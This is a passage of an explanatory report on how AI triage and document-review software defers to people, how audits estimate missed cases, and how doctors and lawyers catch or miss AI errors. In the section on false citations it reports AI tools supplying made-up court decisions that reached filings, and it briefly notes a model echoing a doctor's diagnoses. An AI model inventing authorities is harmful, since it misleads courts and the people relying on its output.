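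A simple system defers to a person whenever its own confidence falls below a fixed level, regardless of who that person is or whether they are likely to do better. "Learning to defer" methods also estimate how well the person would do. In experiments reported in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), software that learned to defer was more accurate than the simpler kind at every rate of deferral.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) divides the job between a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. Both learn from past cases that include the input (such as an X-ray), the correct answer and the expert's decision. If all mistakes are equally bad and the expert's time is ignored, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

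The decision to defer can also take the radiologist's time into account. Suppose the software has a 96% chance of being right about an X-ray and she has a 97% chance. The software should defer to her if her time is ignored, but not if her time is valued at two percentage points of accuracy, because deferring gains only one. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) likewise adds a fee for consulting an expert to the loss from her errors.

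Mozannar and Sontag also explain why it can help to train the classifier and the rejector together. In their example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of patients. A simple classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. Trained with the rejector, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. They expect the benefit to be larger when the classifier is simple or has little training data.

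These methods need data that hospitals often lack. An X-ray usually has one radiologist's report and no independent record of the right answer, so it's hard to know how often the radiologist is wrong. Collecting extra opinions is expensive, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) tries to limit how many are needed for training.

Even several opinions may be wrong. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a system that decides which lung nodules to refer to a specialist. Its training labels came from radiologists' assessments rather than tissue samples, so it could learn to repeat their mistakes. The system can produce guarantees that a hospital's safety officer could check, such as a combined error of at most 25.6% with 95% probability, but that bound is far too loose for deciding which patients need no specialist. Nobody has yet tested the system on new patients in a clinic.

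The software's probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning they match real frequencies. Of the X-rays it gives a 0.1% chance of being abnormal, about one in 1,000 should be abnormal. A hospital would need many thousands of such X-rays to check this, since 1,000 would contain only about one abnormal image.

### A calculation with 10,000 chest X-rays

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 1,000 are abnormal. Its software has a sensitivity of 99%, so it flags 990 of the abnormal ones and wrongly clears 10. Specificity is the share of normal X-rays that the software clears. The table uses the lowest and highest specificities that Nash and colleagues cite.

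| | At 28% specificity | At 67% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays cleared | 2,520 | 6,030 |
| Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake | 10 | 10 |
| Total cleared | 2,530 | 6,040 |
| Left for radiologists | 7,470 | 3,960 |
| Share of those left that are abnormal | 13% | 25% |
| Misses among cleared X-rays | 1 in 253 | 1 in 604 |

Radiologists would still read between 40% and 75% of the X-rays, and most of those would be normal. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025) assumes that within five years software could make a human reader unnecessary for 40% of X-rays, a share between those in the two columns. He bases this on studies of outpatients but warns that more evidence is needed and that hospitals may resist the change.

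To apply the deferral rule, the hospital must also know what radiologists would have missed. Suppose they would have caught eight of the 10. The software then causes eight extra misses and saves 2,530 readings at the lower specificity or 6,040 at the higher one. At two minutes a reading, that is about 11 or 25 hours of radiologists' time saved per extra miss. Whether the time saved justifies the extra misses depends on what radiologists do with those hours and which abnormalities the software misses.

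The 99% figure doesn't show which abnormalities the software misses. If 20 of the 1,000 abnormal X-rays showed early lung cancer, the software could miss half of the cancers, catch everything else and still have 99% sensitivity. Software that missed only 10 healed rib fractures would have the same score. A hospital therefore needs separate results for each serious disease, and getting them for rare diseases requires a very large test.

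An average can also hide poor results for a group of patients. Nash and colleagues note that some studies have found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups. If 50 of the abnormal X-rays came from one such group and the software missed five of them, its sensitivity for that group would be 90%. If it also missed five of the other 950, its overall sensitivity would still be 99%.

### What the MASAI trial found

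The best evidence that software can sort medical cases comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Under standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one reader or two and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,915 women. They mainly studied whether AI changed the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. Counting interval cancers is a better test than measuring agreement with a radiologist, because it can reveal cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed.

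| | AI group | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to test whether the AI arrangement was acceptably close to the standard one, allowing up to 20% more interval cancers. The AI arrangement met that criterion, but the results do not establish that it reduced interval cancers, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), although it could have come from the AI's help with detection rather than from the sorting.

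An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The largest possible cut was about 50%, since at least one radiologist had to read every scan. A 44% cut therefore implies that nearly nine in ten scans had only one reader.

A radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, so the trial doesn't show that software can clear scans alone. If the software wrongly judged that a scan needed only one reader, that reader could still find the cancer. If software cleared and reported a chest X-ray by itself, no radiologist would have the chance to catch a mistake. MASAI's results are also less useful to health systems where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, because those systems have no second reading to remove.

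*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation on old breast screening scans in which software alone cleared the scans it classified as normal. In the simulation, the radiologists' workload fell by 62.6% with no meaningful loss of sensitivity.

### Checking a sample of the cleared cases

Once software clears X-rays on its own, a hospital can audit a sample of them to estimate how many were cleared wrongly. If the audit finds no errors, there may still be some, but the result limits how common they are likely to be.

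If a fraction *p* of the cleared X-rays is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones contain no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Even if the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot had no errors among its 250 patients, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.2%, or one error in 84 cases. With one error, the bound would rise to about 1.9%.

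Even with a bound of 1.2%, the software could miss many abnormal X-rays if it clears thousands. If it had cleared 6,040, up to 72 could be abnormal. Since it had correctly flagged 990, its sensitivity might be only 93%, not 99%. In the earlier example, where it had missed 10, a random sample of 250 cleared X-rays would contain none of them about two-thirds of the time.

To rule out more than 10 misses in that pile, the hospital would need to check well over 1,000 X-rays and find no misses. If the software had missed 10, a sample that large would probably include at least one of them. A large audit is therefore more likely to expose a problem, and more reassuring if it finds none.

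Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that a sample used to check for missed cases has to come from the cases the software set aside. Suppose radiologists read every flagged X-ray and none of the cleared ones. Their findings would be the same whether the cleared X-rays were all normal or all abnormal, so checking the flagged ones cannot put an upper limit on the number of misses.

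The bound also depends on two conditions:

- **The rule must stay fixed.** A hospital that finds errors may adjust the software, but it then needs a new sample to test the adjusted version. The same applies if Doctronic tunes its system to approve more renewals.
- **The auditors must be right.** If radiologists catch only 80% of the abnormal X-rays in the sample, 250 apparently clean cases give a bound of about 1.5% instead of 1.2%.

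Audit sampling also counts all errors equally, however serious they are. A hospital more concerned about missed cancers than missed fractures could audit more cases from older patients and smokers, in whom a missed finding is more likely to be serious.

### How lawyers estimate missed documents

Lawyers use the same reasoning in disclosure, which Americans call discovery. A document is responsive if it falls within the other side's request. Recall is the share of responsive documents that a review finds, which is the same measure as sensitivity. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are responsive, and lawyers estimate it by sampling the discard pile.

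This check can fail if people have also made mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Software chose which documents people should review and left the rest unread:

| | Reviewed and marked responsive | Reviewed and marked not responsive | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
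| Responsive documents in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

If the lawyers sample only the unread documents, they estimate that they have found 250,000 of 330,000 responsive documents, a recall of 76%. If they sample all three piles, they find that reviewers rejected many responsive documents, and the estimate falls to 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, advises lawyers for plaintiffs, and plaintiffs often benefit from stricter checks. But American courts have ordered samples from all three piles in several cases, including those over chicken prices, insulin prices and assaults on Uber passengers.

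### Recent results for generative AI

A similar gap appeared in a study published by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026, which compared two ways of reviewing 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A 24-person team reviewed them with the help of active learning, in which software learns from reviewers' decisions which documents to show them next. Separately, a lawyer used Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR, which classified the documents itself.

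The team sampled the documents it had discarded and found none that were responsive, which implied a recall of 100%. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without seeing the earlier decisions. He marked 73 as responsive, and the team had found only 47 of them, or 64%. Reviewers had seen and rejected nearly all the others. Cameron argues in *Gen AI TAR* that a check has to cover the people as well as the software.

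By the same measure, aiR found 64 of the 73, or 88%. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, adds that aiR took 18 hours of a lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the team. He co-wrote the study, and his account appears on Relativity's website. He puts the elusion rate at 1% for aiR and 3% for the team. Responsive documents were rare, so even with a 1% elusion rate, aiR missed about 12% of them.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, dispute the comparison. The active-learning software had to select a document and a junior lawyer had to approve it, whereas aiR's selections counted without approval. Applying the same conditions to both tools removes aiR's advantage:

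| | Active learning | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Recall if a junior lawyer must also approve | 64% | 59.5% |
| Recall if the software decides alone | 97.2% | 88% |

The 97.2% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the active-learning software had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents by the time it reached that level. Handing over so many would make the useful ones hard to find. Cormack and Grossman also tested a more selective version of active learning, trained on junior lawyers' decisions about 2,000 documents, and found that it roughly matched aiR. These results are not strong evidence that either approach is generally better, because they all come from one set of documents and Cormack and Grossman have long promoted active-learning methods.

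Such comparisons depend on who decides which documents are responsive. Of the documents that either the junior lawyers or the expert marked as responsive, both marked only 32%. The expert also changed his mind about 10 documents after seeing aiR's explanations. Nobody tested whether those changes were correct, but if they were, Cameron calculates that the expert's first reading missed at least 12% of the responsive documents he had seen.

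### What courts and lawyers can verify

An American court has already allowed generative AI to make the final decision on which documents are responsive. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which LinkedIn used aiR to make that decision and had people check samples of each type. The plaintiffs asked for its elusion estimates and error rates. In July 2026 the court refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's production.

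That makes it hard for the other side to detect a deficiency, because the evidence is mostly in documents it has never seen. The elusion estimate would be one of the few ways to find out how many such documents there are. The other side can still look for indirect signs, such as a missing attachment or a gap in someone's emails. But LinkedIn's own lawyers are much better placed to notice a failure, so the safety of the arrangement depends largely on whether they check properly.

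Some documents carry more risk than others, because a party that accidentally hands over a privileged document may lose the privilege. In *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*, Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) simulated software that refers uncertain documents to a lawyer. This reduced the risk by up to 61% compared with fully automatic review, while sending lawyers fewer than a quarter of the documents. The documents were synthetic, so real ones may be harder to sort. Sinha and colleagues also warn that an early misclassification can spread unnoticed through later steps of a review.

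Audit sampling works best for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a document is responsive. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that it is harder to apply to text written by generative AI because each document is unique, so there is no settled set of right answers to measure against. Checking a document can also take as much work as writing it. A low average error rate may matter little, because a single invented citation in a court filing is a serious failure. A firm could let software sort documents based on a good sample, but that sample would not justify filing the software's legal arguments unread.

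### When the cases change

An error rate measured last year may not hold for this year's patients. Nash and colleagues warn that software can get worse when patients, scanning equipment, diagnostic criteria or reporting standards change. They don't measure the size of this effect for chest X-rays. Even software that performs as before can make more mistakes in a new setting.

Vasilev and colleagues report that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays are abnormal, depending on the study. Software with 99% sensitivity would miss one abnormal image in 10,000 X-rays at the low end and 20 at the high end. A hospital that tested the software on healthy people at a screening clinic should therefore test it again before using it in an emergency department.

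The people who receive deferred cases change too. A specialist may be available during the day and only a trainee at night, and their time becomes scarcer as the queue grows. A fixed rule for deferring cases could send a trainee cases on which she is less reliable than the software, or leave the software with cases that an available specialist would handle better. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies how a system can keep learning when the available experts differ from case to case.

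Regular audits can reveal such changes, but small audits take longer to do so. Suppose the share of misses among cleared X-rays rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. A monthly sample of 250 would then contain three misses on average instead of one. Because monthly counts vary by chance, the hospital might need several months of samples to be confident that the rate had changed. It could respond faster by returning all X-rays to radiologists whenever it changed its scanners or began serving a different group of patients, until a new sample was large enough to estimate the miss rate.

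### Cases that look routine but are not

Software misclassifies some unusual cases as routine because it doesn't receive the information that makes them unusual. Mozannar and Sontag allow for experts who know more than the software, and point out that the hard part is deciding when to defer to them without that knowledge. For example, software that receives only the image can't distinguish a healthy person's normal X-ray from the normal X-ray of a smoker who has lost weight and may still need a CT scan.

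Better training on images would not fix this, but a hospital could apply simple rules before the software sees the image, such as sending a radiologist every X-ray whose request form mentions weight loss or coughing up blood. The software would then clear fewer X-rays, and the rule would fail if the referring doctor left the symptom off the form. Auditors also need to know the patient's symptoms, since a radiologist who sees only the image might agree with the software that it is normal and record no error.

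In law, an earlier filter may remove a case before the software can assess it. LinkedIn ran 25 search strings first and used aiR only on the documents they found. An email that says "go ahead as we discussed" might be crucial but contain none of the search terms. Both steps can miss documents, which lowers overall recall. In an example from ACEDS, search terms find 50% of the responsive documents and the software finds 70% of those, so overall recall is 35%. To detect the loss, lawyers would have to sample the documents that the search terms excluded as well as the ones that aiR rejected.

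## Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

A professional who signs off on software's work is supposed to catch its errors before they do harm. The safety she adds depends on how many she catches and whether seeing the software's answer makes her worse at spotting them.

Suppose software misses 30% of hazards and a person working alone misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, the person will also miss 20% of the hazards the software missed, so both will miss 6% of all hazards. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this calculation to argue that even mediocre software can make laboratories safer. If a tired person who misses half of the hazards worked with the same software, both would miss only 15%.

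The calculation assumes that she searches as carefully with the software as without it. Suppose instead that she trusts its output and catches only 40% of the hazards it missed, rather than 80%. The pair then misses 60% of the software's 30%, or 18% of all hazards, which is barely better than the 20% she would miss alone. If she caught only a third of them, the software would add nothing. Radpour acknowledges that the most dangerous errors occur when people defer to a wrong output, but reports no experiment on how often that happens.

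### Cases that are hard for both

Errors can overlap even if the reviewer never sees the software's answer, because some cases are hard for anyone. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, want hospitals to measure this overlap before they adopt a language model. Clinicians would diagnose a set of cases unaided, the model would diagnose the same cases, and the hospital would compare both with the correct answers. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

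| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 20% of the cases that the software gets wrong, but in only 9% of those it gets right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about seven cases instead of 15. A reviewer may therefore catch fewer of the software's errors than her overall accuracy suggests. Breast screening may be a real example. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI.

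Most hospitals would probably have to pool their records to get enough cases with settled answers for this audit. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed, for example, 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a model and reviewer whose errors were unrelated would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

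### Why CheXpert did not make radiologists more accurate

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, first circulated in 2023) is the most detailed study of how experts use software's advice. The researchers hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The software was CheXpert, a 2019 algorithm trained on about 250,000 X-rays. It gives the probability that a patient has each of several conditions.

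The radiologists worked under four conditions, in random order:

- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray with CheXpert's probabilities
- the X-ray with the patient's clinical history
- the X-ray with both

The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's reasons for the X-ray, none of which CheXpert received. In one version of the experiment, each radiologist assessed the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

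CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Giving them its probabilities did not improve their average accuracy, but giving them the clinical history did. The radiologists did use CheXpert's probabilities, since their estimates moved towards them. This improved accuracy when CheXpert's prediction was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the prediction was uncertain or the radiologist was already confident.

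Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. Radiologists gave CheXpert too little weight compared with their own reading ("automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias). That alone would only have reduced the benefit. But they also treated CheXpert's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same image.

A radiologist who treats the software's opinion as independent of her own, when both rest on the same evidence, becomes too confident and may order treatment that the evidence doesn't justify. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the patients in a group have a condition. The radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 70%, and the software also gives 70%. If these were independent pieces of evidence, she could multiply the odds of 7 to 3 together to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both opinions rest on the same shadow,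 the second adds little and the probability should stay close to 70%.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. This supports separating their roles, although Rajpurkar, who proposed separate roles in his editorial with Topol, is also an author of this paper. The result depends on the mistakes radiologists make when combining the AI's assessment with their own. If training could correct those mistakes, many more patients would be better off with a radiologist who uses AI.

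*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which people also underused good advice. They kept relying on their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

### What experiments since 2024 add

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but most of the experiments behind this finding predate doctors' use of language models. Kohnen's master's thesis, *What Makes Human-AI Collaboration Work in Organisations*, starts from the same result and treats it as a management problem. After 28 interviews at about 22 firms, Kohnen concluded that deciding beforehand what the software should do matters more than warning users afterwards. Interviews can't test that conclusion, but it fits the radiology results.

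Trials with language models, several of which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, have mostly repeated the pattern. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial by Goh's group, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. A 2026 meta-analysis by G. Wang and colleagues found that doctors with a language model usually beat doctors without one on several measures of diagnosis. But Amoei and colleagues note that doctors with a model did not reliably beat the better of the doctor or the model alone.

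These newer results favour hospitals giving doctors the software rather than having them work without it. They are less encouraging about doctors as a safeguard, because average performance can rise even while doctors miss more of the software's errors.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, to test whether doctors catch a language model's mistakes. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

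| | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong suggestion was probably larger.

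The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, compared decisions made with and without AI, using an older kind that scored the likelihood of three diseases. They asked 259 American clinicians to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. On the decisions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without its predictions and 50% with them.

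Some of what looks like deference to the software in such studies is people and software making the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. The researchers did not plant errors because the assistant made enough on its own.

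When the assistant was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched its wrong one 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. About 70% of the matches made with the suggestion visible might therefore have happened without it, because the case misled both the doctor and the software. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.89 to 5.19).

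The assistant was still useful overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without. However, the cases were deliberately difficult, and the doctors without AI could not look anything up, although they could in a real clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Experience somewhat helps reviewers catch the software's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

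| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at normal performance would not notice that its trainees were much worse at catching the software's mistakes. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

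Other results are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read samples with and without AI. They adopted a wrong AI answer, and did worse because of it, in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. That suggests the overall harm was small, but the total includes observations in which the AI was right, so the figure doesn't show how often pathologists caught the AI's mistakes.

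### Why rare errors are harder to spot

A reviewer has good reason to be less suspicious of software that is usually right. Suppose she notices an oddity that is ten times as common in wrong outputs as in right ones. If the software is wrong in one case in five, this output has about a 71% chance of being wrong. If the software is wrong in one case in 100, the chance is only about 9%. With the more accurate software, she will usually be right to ignore the oddity, but she will miss some real errors by doing so. Her attention also fades when she finds nothing, which Radpour calls the vigilance decrement.

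Doctors may be slow to recognize an AI system's mistakes even when they see the evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors an AI system that wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who would respond strongly to a drug and those who would not. The doctors treated the patients one at a time and saw the results. Both groups responded equally, but the doctors still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

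The advice was wrong in half of the cases in the Pakistani trial and in 30% of the later mammograms in the Dratsch study. Errors are usually much less frequent in a hospital or law firm, so reviewers there may catch a smaller share of them than the participants did.

Better software can still make the process safer. Suppose its error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 40% because she is less alert. The share of cases that end with an error drops from 2% to 0.6%. But she catches four errors in every 1,000 cases instead of 80. Her employer pays for 250 reviews for each error she catches, compared with about 12 before. It may reasonably ask whether her time would do more good elsewhere.

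*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. Clinical notes are relatively easy to check because the doctor took part in the conversation. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to find, since the doctor has to remember something that isn't on the page. In simulations, editing each draft took 4.5 minutes on average.

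### False citations in court

Citations are easy to check, yet English courts have received many false ones. In *Ayinde* (2025), a housing challenge against a London council, the claimant's written case relied on five decisions that did not exist. The council's lawyers discovered this when they could not find the decisions. In the court's view, the barrister had either invented the cases deliberately or used generative AI despite denying it.

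The same judgment dealt with a second claim, *Al-Haroun*, against a Qatari bank. Of the 45 authorities cited in that claim, 18 did not exist, and some of the real ones did not support the argument. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools.

These failures differ from those in the medical trials. The doctors in Pakistan considered a wrong suggestion and found it convincing, whereas the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* never checked the citations. Teaching lawyers to recognise invented cases would not have helped him, but software that blocks a filing until someone has opened every cited decision might have. Adding more lawyers does not guarantee that someone will catch the errors either. Two firms were behind one filing in *Lacey v. State Farm*, and its false citations still reached the court.

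Nobody knows how common the problem is. The Solicitors Regulation Authority received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in a year, but that count covers only England and Wales and excludes unreported cases. There is no matching figure for how many documents lawyers prepared with AI, so the count can't be converted into an error rate. The count could also rise because judges and opponents have started checking more carefully.

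Still, false citations are more likely to be discovered than most medical errors, because an opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up every case. A patient whose X-ray report is wrong has no opponent checking it. Court records probably reveal more invented cases than misleading summaries of real ones, because misleading summaries take longer to expose.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

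The best direct evidence supports displaying the software's uncertainty. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. Each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and saw a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light beside each answer. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

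The ratings came from three other language models, which may make the result too optimistic. Models can probably recognise an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one they would make themselves. If all three share ChatGPT's mistake, the doctor sees a green light next to a wrong answer. The trial also used the traffic light and the general accuracy figure together, so it can't show which one produced the effect. CheXpert already displayed its uncertainty as a probability, and this did not raise radiologists' average accuracy.

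Hiding doubtful predictions had mixed results. In one arm of the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the screen replaced every wrong prediction, and a few correct ones, with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. Accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians more often failed to give a needed treatment, especially if they had not used AI at work before. They may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the disease.

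This is a problem for systems that defer to a person within a case, because they rely on her deciding as she would without software, and these clinicians did not. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. In practice the diagnoses would not be known in advance, so some wrong predictions would still be shown.

Source links help when the software is right but can do harm when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease. Each doctor answered alone, then saw the software's answer with links to its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change the original answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

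The links seemed to affect how doctors handled disagreement:

| | No source seemed to support the software | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, software right: she adopted its answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Doctor right, software wrong: she kept her own answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive sources at random, so doctors may have judged a source supportive because they already found the answer persuasive. Still, a lawyer faces the same danger when a link opens a real court decision and a passage in it appears to support the argument.

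Whether an explanation helps reviewers depends heavily on its form. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly divided 101 radiologists into four groups that received different kinds of help from GPT-4 or none. A step-by-step account of the reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help. A list of five possible diagnoses brought no clear improvement. When the list's top suggestion was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% when the step-by-step account gave a wrong diagnosis.

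In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who were given a list of alternatives by GPT-4 often seem to have taken the first item rather than weighing the alternatives. Comparing the list with step-by-step reasoning isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and only 65% when it made a list. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of the step-by-step account was no longer statistically significant.

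### Judging before seeing the output

Amoei and colleagues recommend that doctors record their own judgement before seeing the software's answer. Doctors can then compare the two, and if they differ, the doctor and the hospital know the case needs another look. Whether the doctor recorded her judgement first may also matter to jurors if a patient later sues.

There is little evidence that having reviewers answer before they see the software's answer prevents errors. Every doctor in the Chanda study answered first, and they still abandoned a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the software was wrong. They might have done worse without answering first, but the study had no comparison group that skipped this step. Amoei and colleagues also cite a trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

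In another randomised trial that they cite, the software sometimes copied the doctor. Its answer included all of her diagnoses in 48% of a small sample of cases when it answered after her, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants two separate opinions therefore has to hide the doctor's answer from the software, as well as the software's from the doctor.

A more certain benefit of judging first is that it lets a hospital measure its reviewers. If the hospital records both answers, it can count how often a doctor gives up a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong one. When she sees only a finished draft, as in the g-AMIE trial, nobody knows what she would have decided alone. Because judging first takes so much of a doctor's time, a hospital might require it only for a random share of cases and for the most dangerous conditions.

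### Planted errors and second reviewers

Planting known errors is a good way to measure how many reviewers catch, but there is little evidence that it helps them catch more. Hayes (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education*, recommends training radiographers on images and settings that contain deliberate faults, but does not test the idea. It is plausible because planting errors makes them less rare. If software is wrong in one case in 100 and a hospital plants errors in four of the others, the reviewer sees five errors instead of one and has a better reason to stay alert.

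The hospital must pay for the extra reviews and make sure that no planted error reaches a patient. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors but still miss real ones. Wrong advice lowered the Pakistani doctors' scores even after 20 hours of training, so a hospital should test whether practice with planted errors helps reviewers catch real ones in ordinary work before relying on it.

A second reviewer helps more if she works separately. In the example at the start of this section, the software and a reviewer who trusted it together missed 18% of hazards. If a second reviewer who misses 20% of hazards searches the same cases without seeing anyone's answers, and her misses are unrelated to theirs, the combined miss rate falls to 3.6%. If she sees the software's output and catches only 40% of what the others missed, the combined rate falls only to 10.8%. She would do even worse if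 she assumed that the first reviewer had checked properly.

Amoei and colleagues propose that a second clinician review only the cases in which the first clinician and the software disagree. This takes less work than reviewing every case twice, but it can't catch errors that the first clinician and the software share, because they agree on those cases. A hospital could find some of these errors by also sending the second clinician a random sample of the other cases.

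An extra reviewer can also reject correct work. In Cormack and Grossman's recalculation of the document review study, requiring a junior lawyer to approve aiR's selections sharply lowered recall. A firm that adds a reviewer should count both the errors that reviewer catches and the correct results they reject.

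## What happens when software hands back control in real time

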